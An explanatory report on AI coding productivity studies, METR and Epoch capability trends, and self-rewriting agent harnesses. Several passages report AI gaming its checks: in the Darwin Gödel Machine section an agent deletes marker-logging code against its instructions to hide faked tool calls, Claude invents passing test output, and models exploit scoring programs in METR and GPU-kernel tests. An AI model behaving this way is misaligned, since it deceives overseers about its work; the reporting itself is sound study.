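The best record over a longer period comes from a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

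The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. That increase includes the effects of everything else that changed in between. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after starting to use AI, and compared that with the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same. For example, if a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 (1.5 times as many) while those colleagues go from 20 to 24 (1.2 times as many), the effect attributed to AI is 1.5 divided by 1.2, or 1.25 times.

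By this method, developers' output rose about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more, reaching 46% above the old level by April 2026. He and colleagues prefer this estimate but trust its direction more than its size. Two other statistical methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant. Those methods may be too strict, because they treat the steep company-wide rise in output in early 2026 as a trend unrelated to AI. Nobody assigned the tools at random, so developers may also have used AI more because they were having a productive period.

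The records show no sign that developers inflated the count to meet the public target, for instance by splitting one change into three. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and very small ones became rarer. Output barely moved when the target was announced and rose when individual developers began using AI. New features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance did. People worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure the value of the added code, and some of the bug fixes may have repaired defects that AI had introduced.

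The extra code roughly doubled the load on each reviewer, because the company's volume of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times. The company coped mainly by using AI to review code. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Even so, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than others to get from first human review to merge. Open-source projects also seem to review AI-assisted work lightly. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

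At the company, He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, and they claim no more than that. The share of pull requests that engineers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality because reviewers had become more lenient. Reversals catch only faults that somebody notices quickly, and they don't show whether the code will be hard to maintain.

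The gain was also expensive. Spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case, with generous budgets and many new projects, so their results are closer to an upper bound than an industry average.

### From code to released software

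*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traces the effect of AI tools beyond merged pull requests to finished products, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers combined with Microsoft's internal records of who used its AI tools. It studies autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, then agents that work while the developer watches, and finally agents that work alone and hand back a finished pull request. The table gives the average developer's output after adopting all three, as a multiple of output before.

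| Measure of output | Multiple of earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 |

Commits rose 180%, projects 50% and releases 30%, so the increases were smaller for measures closer to finished software. Supervised agents alone show the same pattern, raising lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

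Demirer and colleagues explain this by treating software as a chain of stages. Every stage combines material from the stage below with further effort, such as reviewing, testing and deciding what to ship. Suppose AI multiplies the material from below by *A* while the human effort at the next stage stays the same. Output at that stage then grows by the factor

[*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), with *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

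*θ* is the weight of the incoming material, and *σ* is how easily more material can make up for scarce human effort. At *σ* = 0.5, the formula is Amdahl's law. Demirer and colleagues find that *σ* = 0.25 fits their data, which implies a tighter bottleneck than Amdahl's law. The next table sets *θ* to 0.5 only for illustration.

| Growth in incoming material | Output at *σ* = 0.25 | Output at *σ* = 0.5 | Output at *σ* = 1 |
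|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.21 times | 1.33 times | 1.41 times |
| 10 times | 1.26 times | 1.82 times | 3.16 times |
| Unlimited | 1.26 times | 2 times | Unlimited |

At the fitted value, going from twice the code to ten times the code adds almost nothing to finished software, because the people at the next stage are already at their limit. The calculation holds their effort fixed, but developers can move time from writing to reviewing, as some at He and colleagues' company did, or let AI do the reviewing.

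The fit doesn't prove that human bottlenecks are the cause. Demirer and colleagues chose *σ* to match the decline from code to releases, so the model would fit about as well if much of the extra code was needlessly long or unimportant. Either way, growth in code greatly overstates growth in output. This applies to the eightfold rise in merged code that Anthropic reported. Kwa (2026) argues, against some colleagues at METR, that the rise still implies researchers more than doubled their output, provided the code is as good and as concise as before.

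The decline continues after release. Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. New apps increased sharply in Apple's store and among extensions for the Chrome browser, mildly on Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge, an older site for downloading software. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The added apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data can't show which.

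These estimates are observational, and the main risk is that people adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier, before agents were widespread. As a check, they applied the method to two non-AI products and found very small effects, so busy periods are unlikely to explain most of the result.

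The 180% is an average of each developer's percentage increase. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but their combined number of commits rises only 11%. The 30% figure for releases covers only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adopting the tool, which excludes most of the sample. It may therefore miss part of what AI made possible, since it leaves out anyone who published a first program thanks to AI, nor does it measure how much each release contains.

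A third study, *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), analysed more than 30 million commits and found an even smaller effect on total output, with AI raising the quarterly number of code contributions by only 3.6%. The same study produced the 29% estimate for AI-written Python functions in the United States, so much of that code must have replaced code that people would have written themselves.

### Why the results differ, and what the models contributed

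A 19% slowdown and a doubling of pull requests can both be correct. At He and colleagues' company, adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022. In older projects, the estimated increase was 12%, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. METR's first trial used only mature projects, where the benefit seems to be smallest. The studies also measured different things. A developer who runs several agents at once can open more pull requests even if no single task gets faster.

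A study by He and colleagues found a gain of about 12% at first and a doubling only after nine months of use, and they suggest that short studies miss most of the benefit. Developers may slowly learn how to work with agents, but the agents may also have improved over those nine months. The period included Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and AI-written pull requests rose most steeply after the release of Opus 4.5, when many engineers reported a jump.

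He and colleagues tried to separate the effect of practice from that of better models and could not, because each release coincided with a rapid rise in AI use across the company. When they inserted a fake release in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. The test is less clean than they suggest, since they describe August as a month without a launch, while Demirer and colleagues date both Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 to that month. Still, the method doesn't distinguish a model release from a general upward trend, so it can't measure how much the release contributed.

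Demirer and colleagues offer better evidence that the models themselves mattered, since the effects they measured over time followed the dates of major launches. But a launch can bring a new harness, publicity and interest from colleagues as well as a new model. None of these studies varied the model while keeping the harness the same. Both METR experiments compared AI with no AI, and the two large studies of output observed whatever tools people were using.

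## Whether public capability measures show progress speeding up

Checking whether AI is improving faster requires the same measurement on many models over several years. METR's time horizons, which cover software and related technical work, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which covers a wider range of tests, are two public series that come close. Both show faster progress since about 2024. In 2026 the ECI kept climbing at roughly that faster rate, while the newest models were too capable for METR's tasks to measure precisely.

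### How METR builds a time horizon

METR first times professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, as they complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays them to work as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight counts as four hours long. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses estimates.

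METR then gives a model the same tasks inside a harness, six times each, and reviewers look for runs that passed the automatic check without doing the work. Finally, it fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the predicted chance of success is one half.

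The curve of success rate against task length can be very shallow. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd quotes early time horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 of 14 hours at 50% success and one hour at 80%. Those two points imply a *β* of about 0.53, which gives about 66% success on four-hour tasks and 40% on 30-hour tasks. When the curve is this shallow, a small error in the success rate greatly changes the estimated horizon. If the model's true success rate on 14-hour tasks were 55% instead of 50%, its 50% horizon would be about 20 hours.

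A 14-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them much faster. METR's tasks are self-contained, and it compares the people who do them to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project, so a 14-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can do 14 hours of an experienced employee's work.

### The series and its doubling times

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
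|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
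| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours | not measurable |

The values up to Opus 4.5 come from the larger task suite that METR (2026) introduced in January. In March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, lowering recent values by up to 20%. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which took them from METR's website.

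METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. The January data gave the same seven months for the whole period, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Later estimates are slower than the 89-day figure. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the horizon was doubling roughly every four months, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the same figure. Over a year, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 3.3, a four-month one by 8, and an 89-day one by 17.

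The 89-day figure depends partly on which tasks METR chose. The old task suite gave 109 days for the same period. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and calls the trend "somewhat sensitive to task composition".

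A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans may also add more difficulty for AI at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that the added difficulty is constant. He found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes of human time, but rises steadily outside that range. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed the two-to-30-minute range between 2023 and early 2025, which probably makes the trend fitted since 2024 look too fast. But this can't explain the whole speed-up, because the horizon still doubled about every 113 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, when the best models were already past that range.

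Other critics object to the human times. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's tasks are contrived and that its sample of people is very small and biased. If everyone METR timed took twice as long as they should have, every horizon would be double its correct length, but the doubling time would be the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested several such errors. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The doubling time would change if the error grew with task length, for example if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people and so underestimated how long those tasks take. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data.

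So the doubling time is more trustworthy than any single horizon estimate. There is good evidence that progress has sped up since 2024, but how much it has sped up is much less certain.

### Why the horizons stop being readable above 16 hours

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and others that it usually fails. Its suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of them. Todd puts the longest at about 30 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated by February.

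The lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6, five hours, is below the central estimate for Opus 4.5, so the measurement is compatible with no progress between the two models. The upper end is compatible with a twelvefold increase in ten weeks. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

Mythos Preview's result doesn't settle whether progress is speeding up. Starting from Opus 4.5, a four-month doubling time gives a time horizon of about 11 hours by the end of March 2026, and an 89-day doubling time gives about 14. Mythos Preview's measured horizon of "at least 16 hours" is only slightly above both, and the starting point could be off by a factor of two in either direction. Todd had predicted about 40 hours from the model's other scores, and METR could neither confirm nor rule out that figure with its tasks.

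Cheating also makes the horizon harder to measure. A model can sometimes pass a task by exploiting the scoring program, and METR has to decide whether to count that run as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out. When METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on that choice. At one doubling every four months, the difference between 11 and 270 hours equals about a year and a half of progress.

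METR responded in November with a new set of evaluations. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America, summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. This summary describes fast progress but doesn't show whether the doubling time has shortened again.

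Models did worse on the tasks that need judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The clearest exponential trend is therefore in work that a computer can check.

### How the ECI combines benchmarks

Epoch AI finds that models typically reach the top of a benchmark within one to three years, after which the benchmark no longer measures differences between newer models. The ECI addresses this by linking old and new benchmarks through models tested on both. Epoch AI says the index uses more than three dozen benchmarks and requires at least four scores for each model.

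The method treats a benchmark a little like an exam question. Each model has an ability *θ*, each benchmark has a difficulty *b* and a slope *a*, and the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

A fitting program looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores.

Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, a middle one scores 90% on the easy benchmark and 10% on a hard one, and a new one scores 50% on the hard benchmark. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, the middle model is 2.2 units above the old one, and the new model is 2.2 units above the middle one. The old and new models are therefore 4.4 units apart, although they were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

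The result depends on which benchmarks Epoch includes. A model that is unusually good at something few benchmarks cover will get a lower score than its users might expect.

### The break in 2024

Epoch AI noticed a possible acceleration starting around April 2024. Using data up to December 2025, it estimated that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since then, about 90% faster than before. Its more recent analysis separates models that reason at length before answering from those that don't. The best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first one in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models.

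The two dates don't quite match, and Epoch's table of scores suggests why. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the best model a year later scored only 126.5. Between February and October 2024, scores for models without long reasoning rose to 134.3, or about 12 points a year. The average of 6 points a year combines a nearly flat year with a much faster period. Progress seems to have picked up several months before the first reasoning models came out, although the uncertainty interval for GPT-4's score is about nine points wide, so the flat year may be partly noise.

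In April 2026, Epoch AI ran its curve-fitting test on four measures, checking how well each of eight curves predicted the results of later models. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. A pair of straight lines fitted best overall, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. This pattern means that progress moved to a higher speed and stayed there. But several curves that keep steepening also fitted individual measures well, so Epoch could not rule out continuing acceleration.

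The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools, which is not how laboratories have recently trained them to work. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change.

### Whether 2026 brought a further speed-up

The ECI is the better guide to progress in 2026 because it has no ceiling at 16 hours. The table compares four record-setting models with a straight line that starts at GPT-5 in August 2025 and rises 14 points a year.

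| Model | Release | Score on the line | Actual ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 154.8 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 159.9 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161.7 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 165.0 | 167 | |

The record score rose about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, compared with Epoch's trend of 14 to 15. No model in the table is more than about two points above the trend line, a gap smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Progress at the public frontier therefore looks like a continuation of the faster trend that began in 2024.

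The scores rule out a large further speed-up. If progress had doubled to 28 points a year after GPT-5.2 Pro, the record would have been around 175 by September. A rate of 21 points a year, one and a half times the trend, would have brought it to about 170. Astra's 167 is far enough below that to make this rate doubtful, but noise could easily hide a smaller increase.

Short periods are particularly misleading. From Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the record rose at about 20 points a year. From then until Fable 5 in June, it rose at about 6 points a year. Progress would have appeared to be accelerating in April, but no longer by June.

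Todd wrote his analysis during the fast stretch, after Mythos Preview appeared. Estimates based on Anthropic's figures put Mythos roughly on trend on the ECI, but on AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, it represented about six months of progress in two months. He guessed that Anthropic's version includes more agentic and coding tasks. A reader replied that both comparisons used the same Anthropic data, and that one merely converted the scores to Epoch's scale to allow comparison with other companies' models.

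Todd considered four explanations. The first was that the result was a fluke or that Anthropic was simply catching up. The second was that Anthropic had increased training compute by an unusually large amount, which would be hard to repeat. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as the previous model, which suggests that it was about five times as large. The third was that models were learning general skills of planning and correcting errors that carry over to ever longer tasks. The fourth was that AI had made Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd found the first two most plausible and said that the next one or two big releases would be a test. Those releases stayed close to the trend.

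Epoch's scores at least partly support the idea that Anthropic was catching up. The score of Anthropic's best public model rose about 13 points a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then about 22 points a year up to Fable 5. But Sonnet 4.5 was three points behind GPT-5. Without the three points that closed this gap, Anthropic's later rate would have been about 18 points a year, which is still faster than before. One company may therefore have sped up while the highest score across all companies did not rise any faster.

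In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do on researchers' actual tasks, and that the gap is growing. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which agents completed an estimated 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. His objection is about how well benchmark scores reflect practical ability, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that the scores have risen steadily.

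Newer models have since set further records. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 69.9% on the coding benchmark FrontierSWE v2, against 56.3% for Fable 5.1 and 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Scores from two releases on one benchmark can't show whether improvement has accelerated.

### Why public models may lag behind the laboratories

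Public measures cover only the models that companies release. The Indian Express reports that METR's investigation of Anthropic found three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026. METR's public series lags further because testing takes at least one to two weeks after METR gains access. METR also skips some models. By August it had published no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

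A constant delay between finishing models and releasing them would shift the public curve later without changing its slope, but a growing delay makes progress look slower than it is. If companies held models back for two months at the start of a year and five months at the end, the public would see only nine months of internal progress in those twelve months, and would underestimate the rate by a quarter.

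The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone can be read as showing steady progress with one jump at Mythos. He argues that internal models make this reading untenable, because METR's assessment, which includes them, found that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. But he also reports that the estimate was already about 1.7 before the latest internal models were added. Internal models therefore explain only a small part of the difference between AECI and the public ECI record. Much of the rest must come from AECI covering one company instead of the whole industry and using a different mix of tests.

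### Why a faster trend doesn't identify its cause

Several possible causes of any speedup changed at about the same time. Epoch AI points out that developers began using more reinforcement learning, training models to reason at length and letting them use more compute when answering, all within a few months. Revenue, which pays for chips and researchers, also grew. By Todd's count, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

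New training methods are the explanation that best fits the pattern of gains. Epoch found acceleration in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but none on WeirdML, a benchmark with an unusual setting. Faster research in general would probably have improved results more evenly, although AI-assisted researchers might also concentrate on tasks whose answers are easiest to check.

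AI assistance is an unlikely cause of the 2024 break, the best-documented acceleration in the public record, because the break began before AI could do much of the work of AI research. GPT-4o, one of the best models of mid-2024, had a time horizon of only about five minutes on METR's new tasks. Even in early 2025, the experienced developers in METR's first trial worked more slowly with AI.

By 2026 AI tools were good enough to contribute to AI progress, but their effect may have been too small to see in public scores. Todd cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research that AI had made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive by the time of Mythos Preview. Because progress also depends on compute, Todd estimated that this would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast. A trend of 14 ECI points a year would then rise to about 17, and less than a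 year of public scores isn't enough to detect that difference reliably.

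## Agents that rewrite their own tools around an unchanged model

A coding agent's harness is a computer program, so the agent can edit it. In two research systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) and AIDE² (2026), agents repeatedly rewrote harness code while the models' weights stayed fixed. Both systems ended with much better agents than they started with. A self-sustaining loop also requires better agents to be better at improving agents, and the evidence for that is weak for the Darwin Gödel Machine and inconclusive for AIDE².

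### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003. It would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove mathematically that the change was an improvement. Sakana AI, which helped develop the newer system, calls this requirement impractical in its summary, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*. Whether a new tool helps a coding agent depends on how a particular model uses it, and nobody can prove that in advance. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested changes instead of requiring proof that they were improvements.

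Their system starts with one deliberately crude agent, which consists of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools. One tool runs commands. The other views or overwrites whole files, so the agent has to write out an entire file to change one line. The system then goes through the following steps 80 times:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of every working agent so far.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
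3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. About half of the new agents can.

The choice of parent is random, with odds proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

where *α* is the agent's score and *n* is the number of working agents already descended directly from it. An agent that scores 50% and has four such children gets a weight of 0.10, while one that scores 30% and has none gets 0.12. The weaker agent is slightly more likely to be the next parent, because nobody has yet explored what its code could lead to. The line of descent that led to the best agent included two rewrites that lowered the score, which a search that always built on the current leader would have abandoned.

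The main test was SWE-bench, which gives an agent a real software project and a report of a problem to fix. The system's score rose from 20% to 50%. The best verified open-source agent built by people scored 51% with the same model on the same tasks. On Polyglot, a set of smaller exercises in several programming languages, the system ran on OpenAI's o3-mini and improved from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The winning agent had scored 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search. Such a drop is normal when a search picks the highest of many noisy scores.

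The changes were ordinary engineering. The agents added tools to view part of a file and replace a single passage. They retried when a fix was empty or touched only the tests, and later made several attempts and had a model choose the best. The better agents generally cost more to run, so part of the gain came from extra computing. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

### How much the self-editing contributed

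Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one component removed. The Polyglot scores here are for the 50-task subset.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39% | 28% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30% |
| Always edits the latest agent | 23% | 14% |

When the crude starting agent made every edit, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 in the full system, so most of the gain didn't depend on the editor getting better. The other 11 points are evidence that a better editor helped. So is the share of rewrites that produced a working agent, which was 51% in the full system and 33% with the fixed editor. But the full run cost more than twice as much as the fixed-editor run, and the paper reports repeat runs only for the full system on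 Polyglot. There was also a one-time gain available from fixing the starting agent's file editing, which was so poor that fixing it was bound to help with every later edit.

The benefits of the improved harness transferred very unevenly to other models. On SWE-bench, the researchers tested two other models in both the first harness and the best one from the Claude 3.5 run.

| Model | Starting harness | Evolved harness |
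|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

Claude 3.7 scored no higher than its predecessor in the crude harness but almost ten points higher in the evolved one, which shows that a weak harness can hide an improvement in the model.

On Polyglot, the harness that evolved with o3-mini added only about one point with either Claude model. Claude 3.5 scored 32.0% in the starting harness, slightly more than o3-mini reached after the whole run. The Polyglot results give little support to the claim that the improvements generalise, though Zhang and colleagues present both sets of results as evidence for it. Transfer between benchmarks was also mixed. The agent from the SWE-bench run doubled the starting score on Polyglot, to 28.9%, while the agent from the Polyglot run raised the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%.

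### An agent that cheated on its test

A separate experiment aimed to stop Claude from inventing tool use. Claude sometimes wrote out a test command and a passing result as plain text without running anything. The researchers made real tool calls leave special markers, so that markers in Claude's own text would reveal an imitation. One agent got a perfect score after two rewrites by removing the code that logged the markers, although its instructions said not to change the markers. Claude still invented tool use, but the checker could no longer detect it. Another agent reached 1.67 out of 2 without cheating.

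Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from the agents, which cheated more often when it was not hidden. In the main experiments, they inspected the changes by hand and found no hardcoded answers. Hardcoded answers were a real risk because the model that proposed improvements could see the private tests for failed tasks.

### AIDE² and the hand-built agent

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) describes AIDE², which applies the idea to agents that do machine-learning research. The researchers all work at Weco AI, whose business is a platform that runs such agents, according to the description of Jiang's talk *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research*. They therefore have a commercial interest in the result.

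The system has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives a working program and a measure to improve, such as the accuracy of a model that the program trains. It tries changes until it has used up a fixed budget, then submits one version. The system scores that version on data the agent has never seen, and the agent's grade is its average score over many tasks. In the outer loop, another agent reads the earlier agents' code and grades and rewrites the best one. The system keeps the rewrite only if the grade rises. Because every agent has the same budget, a higher grade can't come from a larger budget, as it could in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

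Throughout the main run, the outer agent was the one Weco's staff had developed for customers over two years. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while the inner agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model. Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the code that the next round edits. But the agent doing the editing never changed, as in the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine where the starting agent made every edit.

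In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the hand-built agent's 0.749. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites. One useful change replaced the entire history that the first agent put into most prompts with a short summary, which made prompts on the held-out benchmarks between 7 and about 50 times shorter. Another useful change was to the search. Instead of continually refining its highest-scoring program, as the first agent had, the final agent divided its effort among five strategies and regularly tried a different strategy on the best program.

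The system selected agents by their grades, so benchmarks it did not use for selection are a fairer test. Higher is better in every row.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent from step 47 | Final agent, step 85 | Hand-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
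| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.6 |

The gains over the starting agent are convincing, and the weather task was unlike anything in the selection set. The advantage over human tuning is less clear. The self-rewriting agent and the hand-built one tie on FML-Bench, their difference on MLE-Bench is about one standard error, and the weather result rests on three runs of a single task. The self-rewriting agent clearly wins only on ALE-Bench, where the hand-built agent was no better than the starting one. Most of the improvement came by step 47, and later rewrites clearly helped only on ALE-Bench.

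The final agent also cheated less. On 38 tests of code for graphics chips, its apparent speed-up mostly vanished or its code crashed in real use 32% of the time, down from 55% for the initial agent. The hand-built agent's rate was 39%. The drop is only nine tests, but it contrasts with the cheating in the Darwin Gödel Machine. One likely reason is that AIDE² chose agents by their scores on hidden data, which makes it harder for an agent to gain by exploiting the score it can see. Srikanth and colleagues could not identify which rewrites were responsible. They also found the final agent hard to interpret, and one of its safeguards against lucky scores had never changed a decision.

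### Whether the better agent was better at improving agents

Srikanth and colleagues tested this directly in what they call an ignition test. They put the evolved agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps, and the hand-built agent in charge for another three. All six runs started by improving that same step-47 agent. The average final grades were 0.780 with the evolved agent in charge and 0.782 with the hand-built one.

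The evolved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the hand-built agent. That could mean it makes improvements faster, but the researchers consider three runs of each too few to tell and say a conclusive test would be prohibitively expensive. Both averages are close to the 0.778 at which the main run ended, as one would expect if the setup were near its limit.

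The two systems' results are compatible. A better editor seems to have helped the Darwin Gödel Machine, which began with an agent that could barely edit a file. AIDE² compared an evolved agent with one that was already good and found no clear difference. This fits a loop that speeds up at first and then stops speeding up, although the two experiments differ in too many ways to prove it. Even a clear win in the ignition test would have shown only one round of better improvement, while self-sustaining feedback requires agents from later rounds to keep winning by as much.

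### One model under two harnesses

Harness effects can be just as large with a leading model and no self-editing. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that players must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model, both published on the same day in September 2026.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
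|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories. Astra did better in this harness with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness with maximum effort. The best run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

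OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory matters. In July the company found that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced only about a sixth as much output.

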